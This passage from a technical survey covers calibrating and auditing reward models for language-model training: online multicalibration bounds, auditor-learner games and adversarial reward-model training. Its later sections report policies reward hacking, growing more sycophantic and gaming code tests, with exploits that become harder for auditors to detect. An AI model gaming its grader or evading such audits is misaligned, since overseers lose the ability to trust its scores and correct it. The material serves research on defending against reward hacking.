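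The draw has to be random because an adversary who could predict the grader's scores could reject every response that scores 0.5 or more and approve the rest, making every score wrong by at least 0.5. Randomizing between neighbouring levels prevents this. Suppose that, for responses like the current one, past scores of 0.6 were too low and past scores of 0.7 were too high by a similar total. The algorithm draws one of the two with equal probability. If the reviewer approves, a score of 0.6 adds 0.4 to the error at that level, while a score of 0.7 removes 0.3 from the error at its level, so the expected increase is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05. If the reviewer rejects, the expected increase is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.05. A finer grid makes the increase smaller.

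Gupta and colleagues prove that such draws exist for many overlapping groups at once. They combine all the running totals into a single loss that is large whenever any one of them is large. If the chance of approval were known, the score could be set to keep the expected increase in this loss small. The minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, then implies that some random draw does as well without that knowledge. After T rounds the largest cell violation is roughly √(log|G|/T), where |G| is the number of groups. The violation has the same form as in the absolute definition, but the average is over the T rounds of the run instead of the one fixed distribution used in the original fit.

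That limit applies to each cell separately, so errors at different score levels can add up. A stricter measure sums the violations at all score levels within each group and takes the largest total. In *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration*, Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla (2025) bound this average error by about T^(−1/3), so the total error grows no faster than about T^(2/3). They note that converting the result of Gupta and colleagues to the stricter measure gives only T^(−1/4). In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) write that recent lower bounds show T^(2/3) is the best possible worst-case rate, even when all the data come from one fixed distribution. A changing policy therefore does not make the worst-case rate worse.

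The table converts these rates into labelled rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Case | Growth of total error | Rounds for average error 0.05 | Rounds for 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant approval rate, no groups | √T | 400 | 10,000 |
| Ten stretches with constant approval rates, no groups | √(10T) | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Worst case with groups | T^(2/3) | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Worst case, converted from Gupta and colleagues | T^(3/4) | 160,000 | 100 million |

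The bound from Ghuge and colleagues includes a factor of √log(6T|G|). With 100 groups and a leading constant of 1, this factor raises the 8,000 rounds in the table to about 700,000. The proof guarantees an error of 0.05 after that many rounds, but the algorithm may get there sooner.

The first two rows come from the algorithm of Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, which benefits from easy sequences without knowing in advance that they are easy. It starts with one interval from 0 to 1 and uses the interval's midpoint as the score. It splits an interval of width w in half after using it about L/w² times, where L is a logarithmic factor. After N uses, the rounding error is up to about N·w and the noise is about √(N·L), so rounding error can exceed the noise after about L/w² uses. An easy sequence needs few splits, which leaves more data for each score.

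A policy that changes at every step has no long stretches of constant approval, and the second row offers no advantage once there are more than about T^(1/3) stretches (20 for T = 8,000). The theorem with groups is more promising for graders because the sequence can be easy even if the approval rate changes in every round, as long as the context predicts the changes and the groups can express the prediction. In the running example, a group for unsupported answers would be enough, since approval depends only on the kind of answer and the policy changes only how often it writes each kind.

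Ratings with more categories need far more rounds to calibrate. In *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration*, Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026) give a worst-case total error of about T^((d+1)/(d+2)) over T rounds for forecasts that give a probability to each of d + 1 possible outcomes. For a five-point rating, an average error of 0.05 would then take about 64 million rounds, though they prove faster rates when the outcome probabilities vary in only a few directions.

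Even 8,000 verdicts would cover only one in 660 responses in a run of 5.3 million. The developer should randomly choose which responses to label after the policy has written them, so that the labelled ones represent the rest.

### What a calibrated run says about one checkpoint

The online guarantee covers the record of the whole run, but it also implies a guarantee about policies. If we draw one labelled round at random and take the policy and grader from that round, the violation in each cell, averaged over the draw, equals the average over the run, up to sampling noise of about 1/√T. The guarantee therefore applies to a randomly drawn checkpoint paired with the grader from the same round.

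Developers rarely release a random checkpoint. Suppose every response in a run scores 0.7. For the first 90% of the run, reviewers approve 72.2% of responses, so the scores are 0.022 too low. In the last 10% they approve only 50%, so the scores are 0.2 too high. The average residual over the run is

0.9 × 0.022 − 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.0002.

The record is almost perfectly calibrated, but the final checkpoint's score is 20 percentage points above its approval rate. In the running total, the early scores that were too low offset later ones that were too high.

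Choosing the checkpoint with the highest average score is no safer. Suppose one of 100 checkpoints writes only responses that score 0.9, reviewers approve 20% of them, and no other checkpoint uses that score. The violation in the record is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The developer would choose this checkpoint because of its inflated score.

To use the guarantee unchanged, a developer can answer each request with a checkpoint drawn at random from the training run. The average score over the run then predicts the approval rate, but including early checkpoints lowers the quality of the answers. If the approval rate rose steadily from 50% to 80% during training, this method would achieve 65%.

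The developer can narrow the gap by adding a time window, "the last tenth of the run", as a group, so that early errors can't offset late ones. A tolerance of α over the whole run still allows an average error of 10α inside the window, so reaching 0.05 there requires α = 0.005, or about 8 million labelled rounds at the worst-case rate. Restarting the algorithm when the window begins reduces this to about 8,000 labels, because the window is then a separate run.

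Restarting works only if the developer knows in advance when the window begins. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues include a component for every possible starting round to control the bias over every unbroken stretch of rounds. Adding windows increases the number of labels needed only slowly. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) gives a general framework that includes online multicalibration, in which the average error grows only with √(log d), where d is the number of requirements. Going from 1,000 cells to 1,000 cells in each of 100 windows multiplies the labels needed by about 1.7. Making the windows short is the greater burden. A window that contains only the final checkpoint would need thousands of labels on that checkpoint, whereas a separate audit can estimate its average gap with 738.

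### When each correction changes the policy

Every refit changes the reward, and the policy then changes in response. The patching algorithm was certain to stop because each patch lowered the squared error on one fixed distribution, but the distribution changes between refits. Lowering the score in the 0.9 cell to 0.34 reduces the squared error per response in that cell by 0.56² ≈ 0.31 for a policy that writes 80% unsupported answers. The same change increases the error by 0.31 for the reference policy, whose responses in that cell are approved 90% of the time.

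The process can therefore settle on a bad policy. Suppose the next-best responses have an accurate score of 0.5. After the cell's score drops to 0.34, training moves the policy to those responses. Reviewers approve half of them, so a new check shows perfect calibration. Further refits change nothing because no new labels come from the old cell. The plain answers in that cell keep their score of 0.34, even though reviewers would approve them 98% of the time.

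Recalibration can also lead to a cycle. Suppose the KL penalty keeps a few responses in the old cell, with the reference policy's mix of nine plain answers to one unsupported answer. Recalibrating on fresh labels then returns the cell's score to 0.90, the policy moves back to the cell, and the share of unsupported answers can grow again. Scoring plain answers at 0.98 and unsupported answers at 0.18 would end both problems.

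*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) analyses predictions that affect what they predict. Kim and Perdomo give the example of a school that predicts which students are unlikely to graduate and then helps them, so that a correct warning looks wrong afterwards. They cite a proof that a rule that refitting leaves unchanged can still be arbitrarily worse than the best rule, as in the case where the policy stayed at 50%.

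In Kim and Perdomo's model, the people or cases come from a fixed distribution, the decision-maker chooses a decision for each, and the outcome depends on both. If we treat the grader's score as the decision, this model leaves out the main problem, because the score changes which responses the policy produces, not how reviewers judge a given response. Kim and Perdomo say that their results do not cover cases where predictions change the distribution of inputs.

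The model does fit if the prompt is the case, the response is the decision and the verdict is the outcome. The grader then predicts the outcome of every possible decision. Let the greedy policy be the one that always writes the highest-scoring response, and suppose the grader's average score is within ε of the approval rate for the greedy policy and for every policy h in some class. Their proof then becomes

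approval(greedy) ≥ score(greedy) − ε ≥ score(h) − ε ≥ approval(h) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than the greedy one. So the greedy policy is within 2ε of the best policy in the class, even if the grader is wrong about many individual responses.

The condition on the class resembles multiaccuracy, with policies in place of groups, and it carries over easily. The condition on the greedy policy is harder, because each correction to the grader changes which policy is greedy. A simple implementation stores the old greedy rule inside each correction. Evaluating the new grader then requires evaluating the previous version once for every possible decision, and so on back to the original. With 10 decisions and 20 corrections, that could mean 10²⁰ evaluations. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by having the predictor return the probabilities for all decisions at once, so the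 computation grows only polynomially. They suspect that some versions of multicalibration carry over naturally and that others are hard to translate efficiently.

Their learning method also needs data in which each case receives a decision chosen uniformly at random, and the number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of decisions. A school with ten kinds of support could collect such data. This is impractical for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens and almost all of them are gibberish.

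A developer can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by using part of each batch of labels for outputs from the reference policy and earlier checkpoints. In the example where the policy settled at 50%, 1,000 labels on the reference policy's outputs would include about 100 from the abandoned cell, and about 90 of those would be approvals. That would be enough to show that 0.34 is far too low for those responses, but not which feature separates them from the ones that reviewers rejected.

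## Adding groups chosen to expose the grader's errors

An adversary can search for the feature that separates responses reviewers approve from those they reject. The developer specifies a large class of possible groups instead of listing every group before the fit, and a second algorithm, the auditor, searches that class for the group where the grader errs most. The developer corrects the grader on that group, and the auditor searches again.

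### A game between a learner and an auditor

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe this loop as a two-player game. The auditor chooses a group, a score level and a direction (too high or too low), and its payoff is the violation in that direction. The learner sets the scores and tries to keep the payoff small. A good answer always exists, because scores equal to the true approval chances would make every violation zero. The learner doesn't know those chances, so the game proceeds in rounds:

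1. The learner starts by scoring every response 0.5.
2. The auditor uses labelled outputs to find the cell with the largest violation.
3. The learner moves the scores in that cell against the error. Hedge, a standard algorithm that favours options with low past losses, determines the size of the move.
4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds proportional to 1/α².
5. The developer uses fresh labels to find the round with the smallest remaining violation and keeps the grader from that round.

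Hedge guarantees that the learner's total excess loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T. If the auditor found a violation above α in every round, the total would grow in proportion to α·T, which exceeds √T once T is large compared with 1/α². With that many rounds, at least one must therefore produce a grader with no violation above α.

In the 0.9 cell, an auditor with a test for unsupported claims triggers the two patches described earlier if the tolerance α is 0.005, but stops without them if α is 0.01. The developer no longer has to guess which group matters, but still has to choose α and supply a class of tests that includes one that picks out the answers with unsupported claims.

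Searching a large class of groups takes few extra labels, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the class's size. The figures in the table come from applying Hoeffding's inequality to a fixed grader with ten score levels, at 95% confidence.

| Class of groups | Number of groups | Labels to estimate every violation within ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| A short list | 100 | 2,100 |
| A long list | 1 million | 4,000 |
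| Every test that fits in 1,000 bits of code | 2^1,000 | 140,000 |
| One group for each setting of a billion 16-bit parameters | 2^(16 billion) | 2.2 trillion |

For an infinite class, Haghtalab and colleagues replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can divide in every possible way. The search still takes a lot of computation, since 2^1,000 groups are too many to check one by one.

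A second version of the game needs about 1/α² labels, compared with 1/α³ for the version above, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both players run Hedge, each round uses one new labelled response, and the final grader picks a round at random each time it scores a response.

The random choice weakens the guarantee. Haghtalab and colleagues show this with two equally common responses: A, which reviewers always reject, and B, which they always approve. One grader scores A and B as 0 and 0.5, and the other scores them as 0.5 and 1. Choosing between the graders at random gives perfect calibration, because reviewers approve half of the responses scored 0.5. Neither grader is calibrated alone, so a developer who draws one and trains a policy on it loses the guarantee.

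### Using the policies themselves as groups

The auditor's class can include whole policies. A new policy's average residual equals E[w · (Y − f)], where the expectation is over the reference policy's outputs and w is the new policy's density ratio, so w acts as a group in which some outputs count more than others. If the class contains the density ratio of every policy that training could reach, and the auditor finds no violation above α, then no reachable policy has an average residual above α. A grader fitted on the reference policy's outputs therefore meets this bound throughout training.

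The label counts in the table assume that group functions lie between 0 and 1, but policy B's density ratio reaches 20. The auditor can divide the ratio by 20 to fit that range, but keeping the policy's average residual below 0.05 then requires a tolerance of 0.0025. By the same inequality, this tolerance requires 400 times as many labels, or nearly 900 trillion for the billion-parameter class. Fewer labels may be enough, since many parameter settings produce almost the same policy, but the calculation gives no reason to expect that the number would be practical.

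The class also depends on the grader, because the ideal KL-penalized policy's density ratio depends on the grader's scores. Every patch therefore changes which policies training can reach, so the auditor has to test the patched grader on the policies that training against it would produce.

Training can push a language model toward almost any response. If it could reach every policy, the condition would require the grader to be accurate on every output. Limiting how far the policy can move helps, but the accuracy required rises quickly as the limit increases. Suppose a grader scores a small share of the reference policy's outputs too high by 1 and scores the rest correctly. For its average error to stay within 0.05 under every policy with a χ² of at most 1, that share can be at most about 1 in 440. The maximum share falls to about 1 in 12,000 if the limit is 31, the χ² of best-of-64, and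 to about 1 in 200,000 at the χ² of best-of-1,000.

### What the adversary may see

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) classifies adversaries by their access to the predictor. When the predictor is a grader, each adversary is a test that receives a response and a verdict, then outputs 0 or 1. The verdict is either the reviewer's real one or a simulated one, which is an approval with probability f(x, y). The grader passes if, for every test in the class, the probability of a 1 differs by at most ε between real and simulated verdicts.

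For example, a test could output 1 when a response is unsupported, scores 0.9 and has an approving verdict. On the reference policy's sample, it would output 1 for 0.18% of responses with real verdicts and 0.9% with simulated ones. The difference, 0.0072, equals the cell's violation.

The table shows how large a grader may have to be to pass. Here s is the size of each test, q is the number of queries it makes, d is the length of the input and c is a constant.

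| Access | What the test can use besides the response and verdict | Sufficient size of grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | about s/ε² |
| Sample | The score of that response | about s/ε² |
| Query | Scores of any responses the test chooses | about s · q^(c/ε²) |
| Code | The grader's full program | about d^(2^(c/ε²)), for tests of polynomial size |

Dwork and colleagues prove that passing tests that have no access to the grader is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and that passing tests with sample access is equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related classes of tests and groups. A policy in training has at least query access, because it generates its own responses and receives their scores. For example, the density ratio of best-of-n depends on the share of other responses to the same prompt that score lower, which a test can find only by querying the grader. An optimizer that follows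 the grader's gradients also uses the grader's weights, so it has code access.

Query access takes a lot of compute because each patch may call the previous grader several times. If each patch needs 64 scores from the version before it, five patches can require 64⁵, or about a billion, calls to the original grader. For best-of-n, a developer can avoid this by comparing every response with the same 64 reference responses and storing the reference responses' scores after each patch.

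No such shortcut works in every case if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true. The conjecture says that counting the groups of k mutually connected points in a network takes time that grows roughly as a power of the network's size, with an exponent proportional to k. Dwork and colleagues construct a prediction problem on networks of d points and a class of tests that each run in about d³ steps with about d queries. For ε = 1/(100k), the running time of any predictor that passes all the tests has an exponent proportional to k, so increasing k lengthens the predictor's running time but not the tests'.

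Their proof divides the inputs into levels of increasing difficulty. A test at one level uses the predictor's answers from the level below to check an answer that would take the test too much computation to find alone. A predictor that passes at every level must therefore solve the hardest problem. The result shows that such cases exist, but not that grading ordinary responses is one of them. It does rule out a general method for turning any class of efficient query-based tests into an efficient grader that passes them.

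### When the policy moves between patches

A patch that reduces squared error on one policy's outputs can increase it on the next policy's outputs, so the count towards the limit of 1/α² patches can restart after each refit. With α = 0.01, the limit is 10,000 patches per policy, so six policies could require up to 60,000.

The developer can at least prevent later patches from undoing earlier ones by requiring the violations to stay below α on all K policies at once. A short argument limits the total to K/α² patches:

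1. Use an equal mixture of the K policies as the fixed distribution. Each policy's density ratio relative to the mixture is at most K.
2. If policy k has a violation above α in some cell, let h be its density ratio inside the cell and 0 elsewhere. Then |E[h · (Y − f)]| is above α, where E is the average over the mixture.
3. Adding the best multiple of h to the scores lowers the mixture's squared error by E[h · (Y − f)]²/E[h²]. This is at least α²/K, because E[h²] is at most K.

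Haghtalab and colleagues obtain the same order of growth when they require multicalibration on several distributions. The total is no smaller than for K separate fits, but the finished grader works for every policy on the list. Its guarantee still does not cover the next policy.

A related method covers policies that don't exist yet, as long as they stay within a χ² limit of the reference policy. Whenever a check finds that a new policy's average residual exceeds ε in size, the developer adds a multiple of that policy's density ratio w to the grader:

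f_new = f + η · w, with η = E_new[Y − f] / E[w²].

The developer raises any score below 0 to 0 and lowers any score above 1 to 1, which can only reduce the error. By the same calculation as in step 3, each correction lowers the squared error on the reference policy's outputs by at least ε²/(1 + χ²). That distribution never changes, so the count of corrections never restarts. If the Brier score starts at 0.16, ε is 0.05 and χ² stays at or below 5.4, at most 410 corrections are possible. At the χ² of best-of-1,000 sampling, the limit is about 32,000.

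With policy B, this method finds a group that the developer never described. The policy's average residual is −0.108 and E[w²] is 6.4, so η is about −0.017. The ratio is 20 for unsupported answers and 5 for plain ones, so the correction lowers the score of unsupported answers from 0.9 to 0.56 and that of plain answers from 0.9 to 0.82. The grader now scores plain answers higher, but both scores are still far from the correct values of 0.18 for unsupported answers and 0.98 for plain ones.

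The method is difficult to use in practice. At 738 labels per check, 410 corrections would take about 300,000 labels. Scoring a response would also require its probability under every policy that had triggered a correction, so the developer would have to store and run those policies. The χ² limit is also hard to stay within when responses are long.

### Adversarially trained reward models

Researchers who build adversaries for reward models mostly work without these guarantees. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a policy as the auditor, rewarding it for responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They keep the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pair each with an ordinary response marked as better. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training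 data and retrain the reward model.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. In a test with a gold model, the peak gold score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the decline started later.

Because the method uses no new human verdicts, it depends on the second model being right. Human reviewers checked 50 pairs for each of three large reward models and agreed that the adversarial response was worse in 79% to 100% of them. The method also misses any error that both models share. It took about three times the computation of ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect this was because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

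In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate auditor alongside a policy that looks for exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that the response is genuine. The exploiting policy earns more when it gets a high reward undetected. Ordinary training then multiplies each reward by a power of the auditor's estimate. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

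| Training | Sycophancy rate | Rate of gaming code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the auditor's estimate | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The last two rows use responses from the same exploiting policy, so the comparison suggests that the auditor adds something beyond better training data. Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor before the final training run, arguing that it has already been exposed to a policy optimized harder to evade it. But the new policy trains on the auditor's estimates as well as the reward, so the auditor becomes part of the grader and its errors can raise the reward. The product also no longer estimates the approval rate unless the developer recalibrates it.

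Training a grader to resist one kind of attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained scoring models against several kinds of text manipulation and found that protection against one kind often didn't carry over to the others. Combining the training methods gave broader protection, and policies trained with the resulting reward models showed less reward hacking.

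*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) shows the restart problem. The researchers collected the exploits from one training run and added about 15,000 new comparisons to the reward model's original 30,000. The retrained model had similar accuracy on the test set. When a policy trained against it, scores on a separate evaluation again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the exploits differed from those in the first run.

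Repairing the grader several times before training helps with this. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes an adversary that attacks written scoring criteria, then attacks them again after each repair. The adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair, so a single round would have left most of those criteria exploitable. Repeated repair raised the overall score on the tasks from 0.506 to 0.533.

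Successfully repairing a grader can also damage its calibration. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) studies graders that score each step of a solution. Repair removed every exploit detected on a set of mathematics problems, though a new attack still found some ways to raise scores. The repaired graders ranked solutions better, but their Brier scores got worse because the graders' scores had become inflated. A developer who needs probabilities should refit the calibration after adversarial training.

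### Whether anyone can measure the remaining error

After the last patch, a developer may want to know how far the grader is from perfect multicalibration. A natural measure is the smallest average change in its scores that would make every group perfectly calibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that no finite number of labels is enough to estimate this distance in general.

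Suppose three kinds of answer, A, B and C, are equally common, and reviewers approve every B and reject every A and C. The groups are "A or B" and "B or C", and the grader gives every answer 0.5. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so the grader is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is zero.

Now suppose reviewers approve one in a million answers of kind C. A single score no longer fits both groups. Among graders that depend only on the kind of answer, the only perfectly multicalibrated one gives each kind its true approval chance. The distance jumps from 0 to about 0.5. However many labels the developer collects, they can't rule out an even smaller chance if the sample contains no approvals of kind C.

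The violations the auditor uses don't have this problem. In the example, the largest one rises from zero to less than one in a million, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of labels needed to estimate it. A developer can therefore check a claim of α-multicalibration under the absolute definition, but a small α doesn't mean a small change would make the grader perfect.

Derhake and colleagues also consider measuring each group's distance to calibration, weighting it by the group's size, and taking the largest result. This maximum can be small even when reducing it much further would require a large change to the scores. They propose two equivalent replacements that avoid both problems. One smooths out the sudden jumps, and the other requires calibration on intersections of groups. Gopalan and Hu write that even for ordinary calibration, no single measure yet has all the properties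 they want, including efficient estimation and stability under tiny changes to the scores.

### Exploits that survive repeated fixing

An auditor removes the exploits it can find, so those that remain tend to be the hardest for it to detect. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, expects the same result when developers fix training environments after noticing a model exploiting them. It asks whether a theoretical model could describe this process and predict whether the resulting exploits become more complex. The institute knows of no earlier work on the question.

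A simple calculation shows the selection effect. Suppose a grader has 100 exploits, of which 90 are easy to find and 10 are hard. In each round, the auditor has a 50% chance of finding each remaining easy exploit and a 1% chance of finding each remaining hard one, and the developer fixes whatever the auditor finds. The auditor finds about 45 exploits in the first round and an average of 0.2 in the tenth. This 250-fold drop looks like near-complete success, but the number of exploits has fallen only 11-fold, to about 9, and almost all of those are hard to find.

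This calculation assumes that fixes never create new exploits and that the policy doesn't adapt. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that in simulations of repeated patching, exploits kept accumulating over 100 rounds, and later ones often used the same mechanism in a less obvious form. Wang and colleagues warn that a grader and policy that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that the grader no longer detects.
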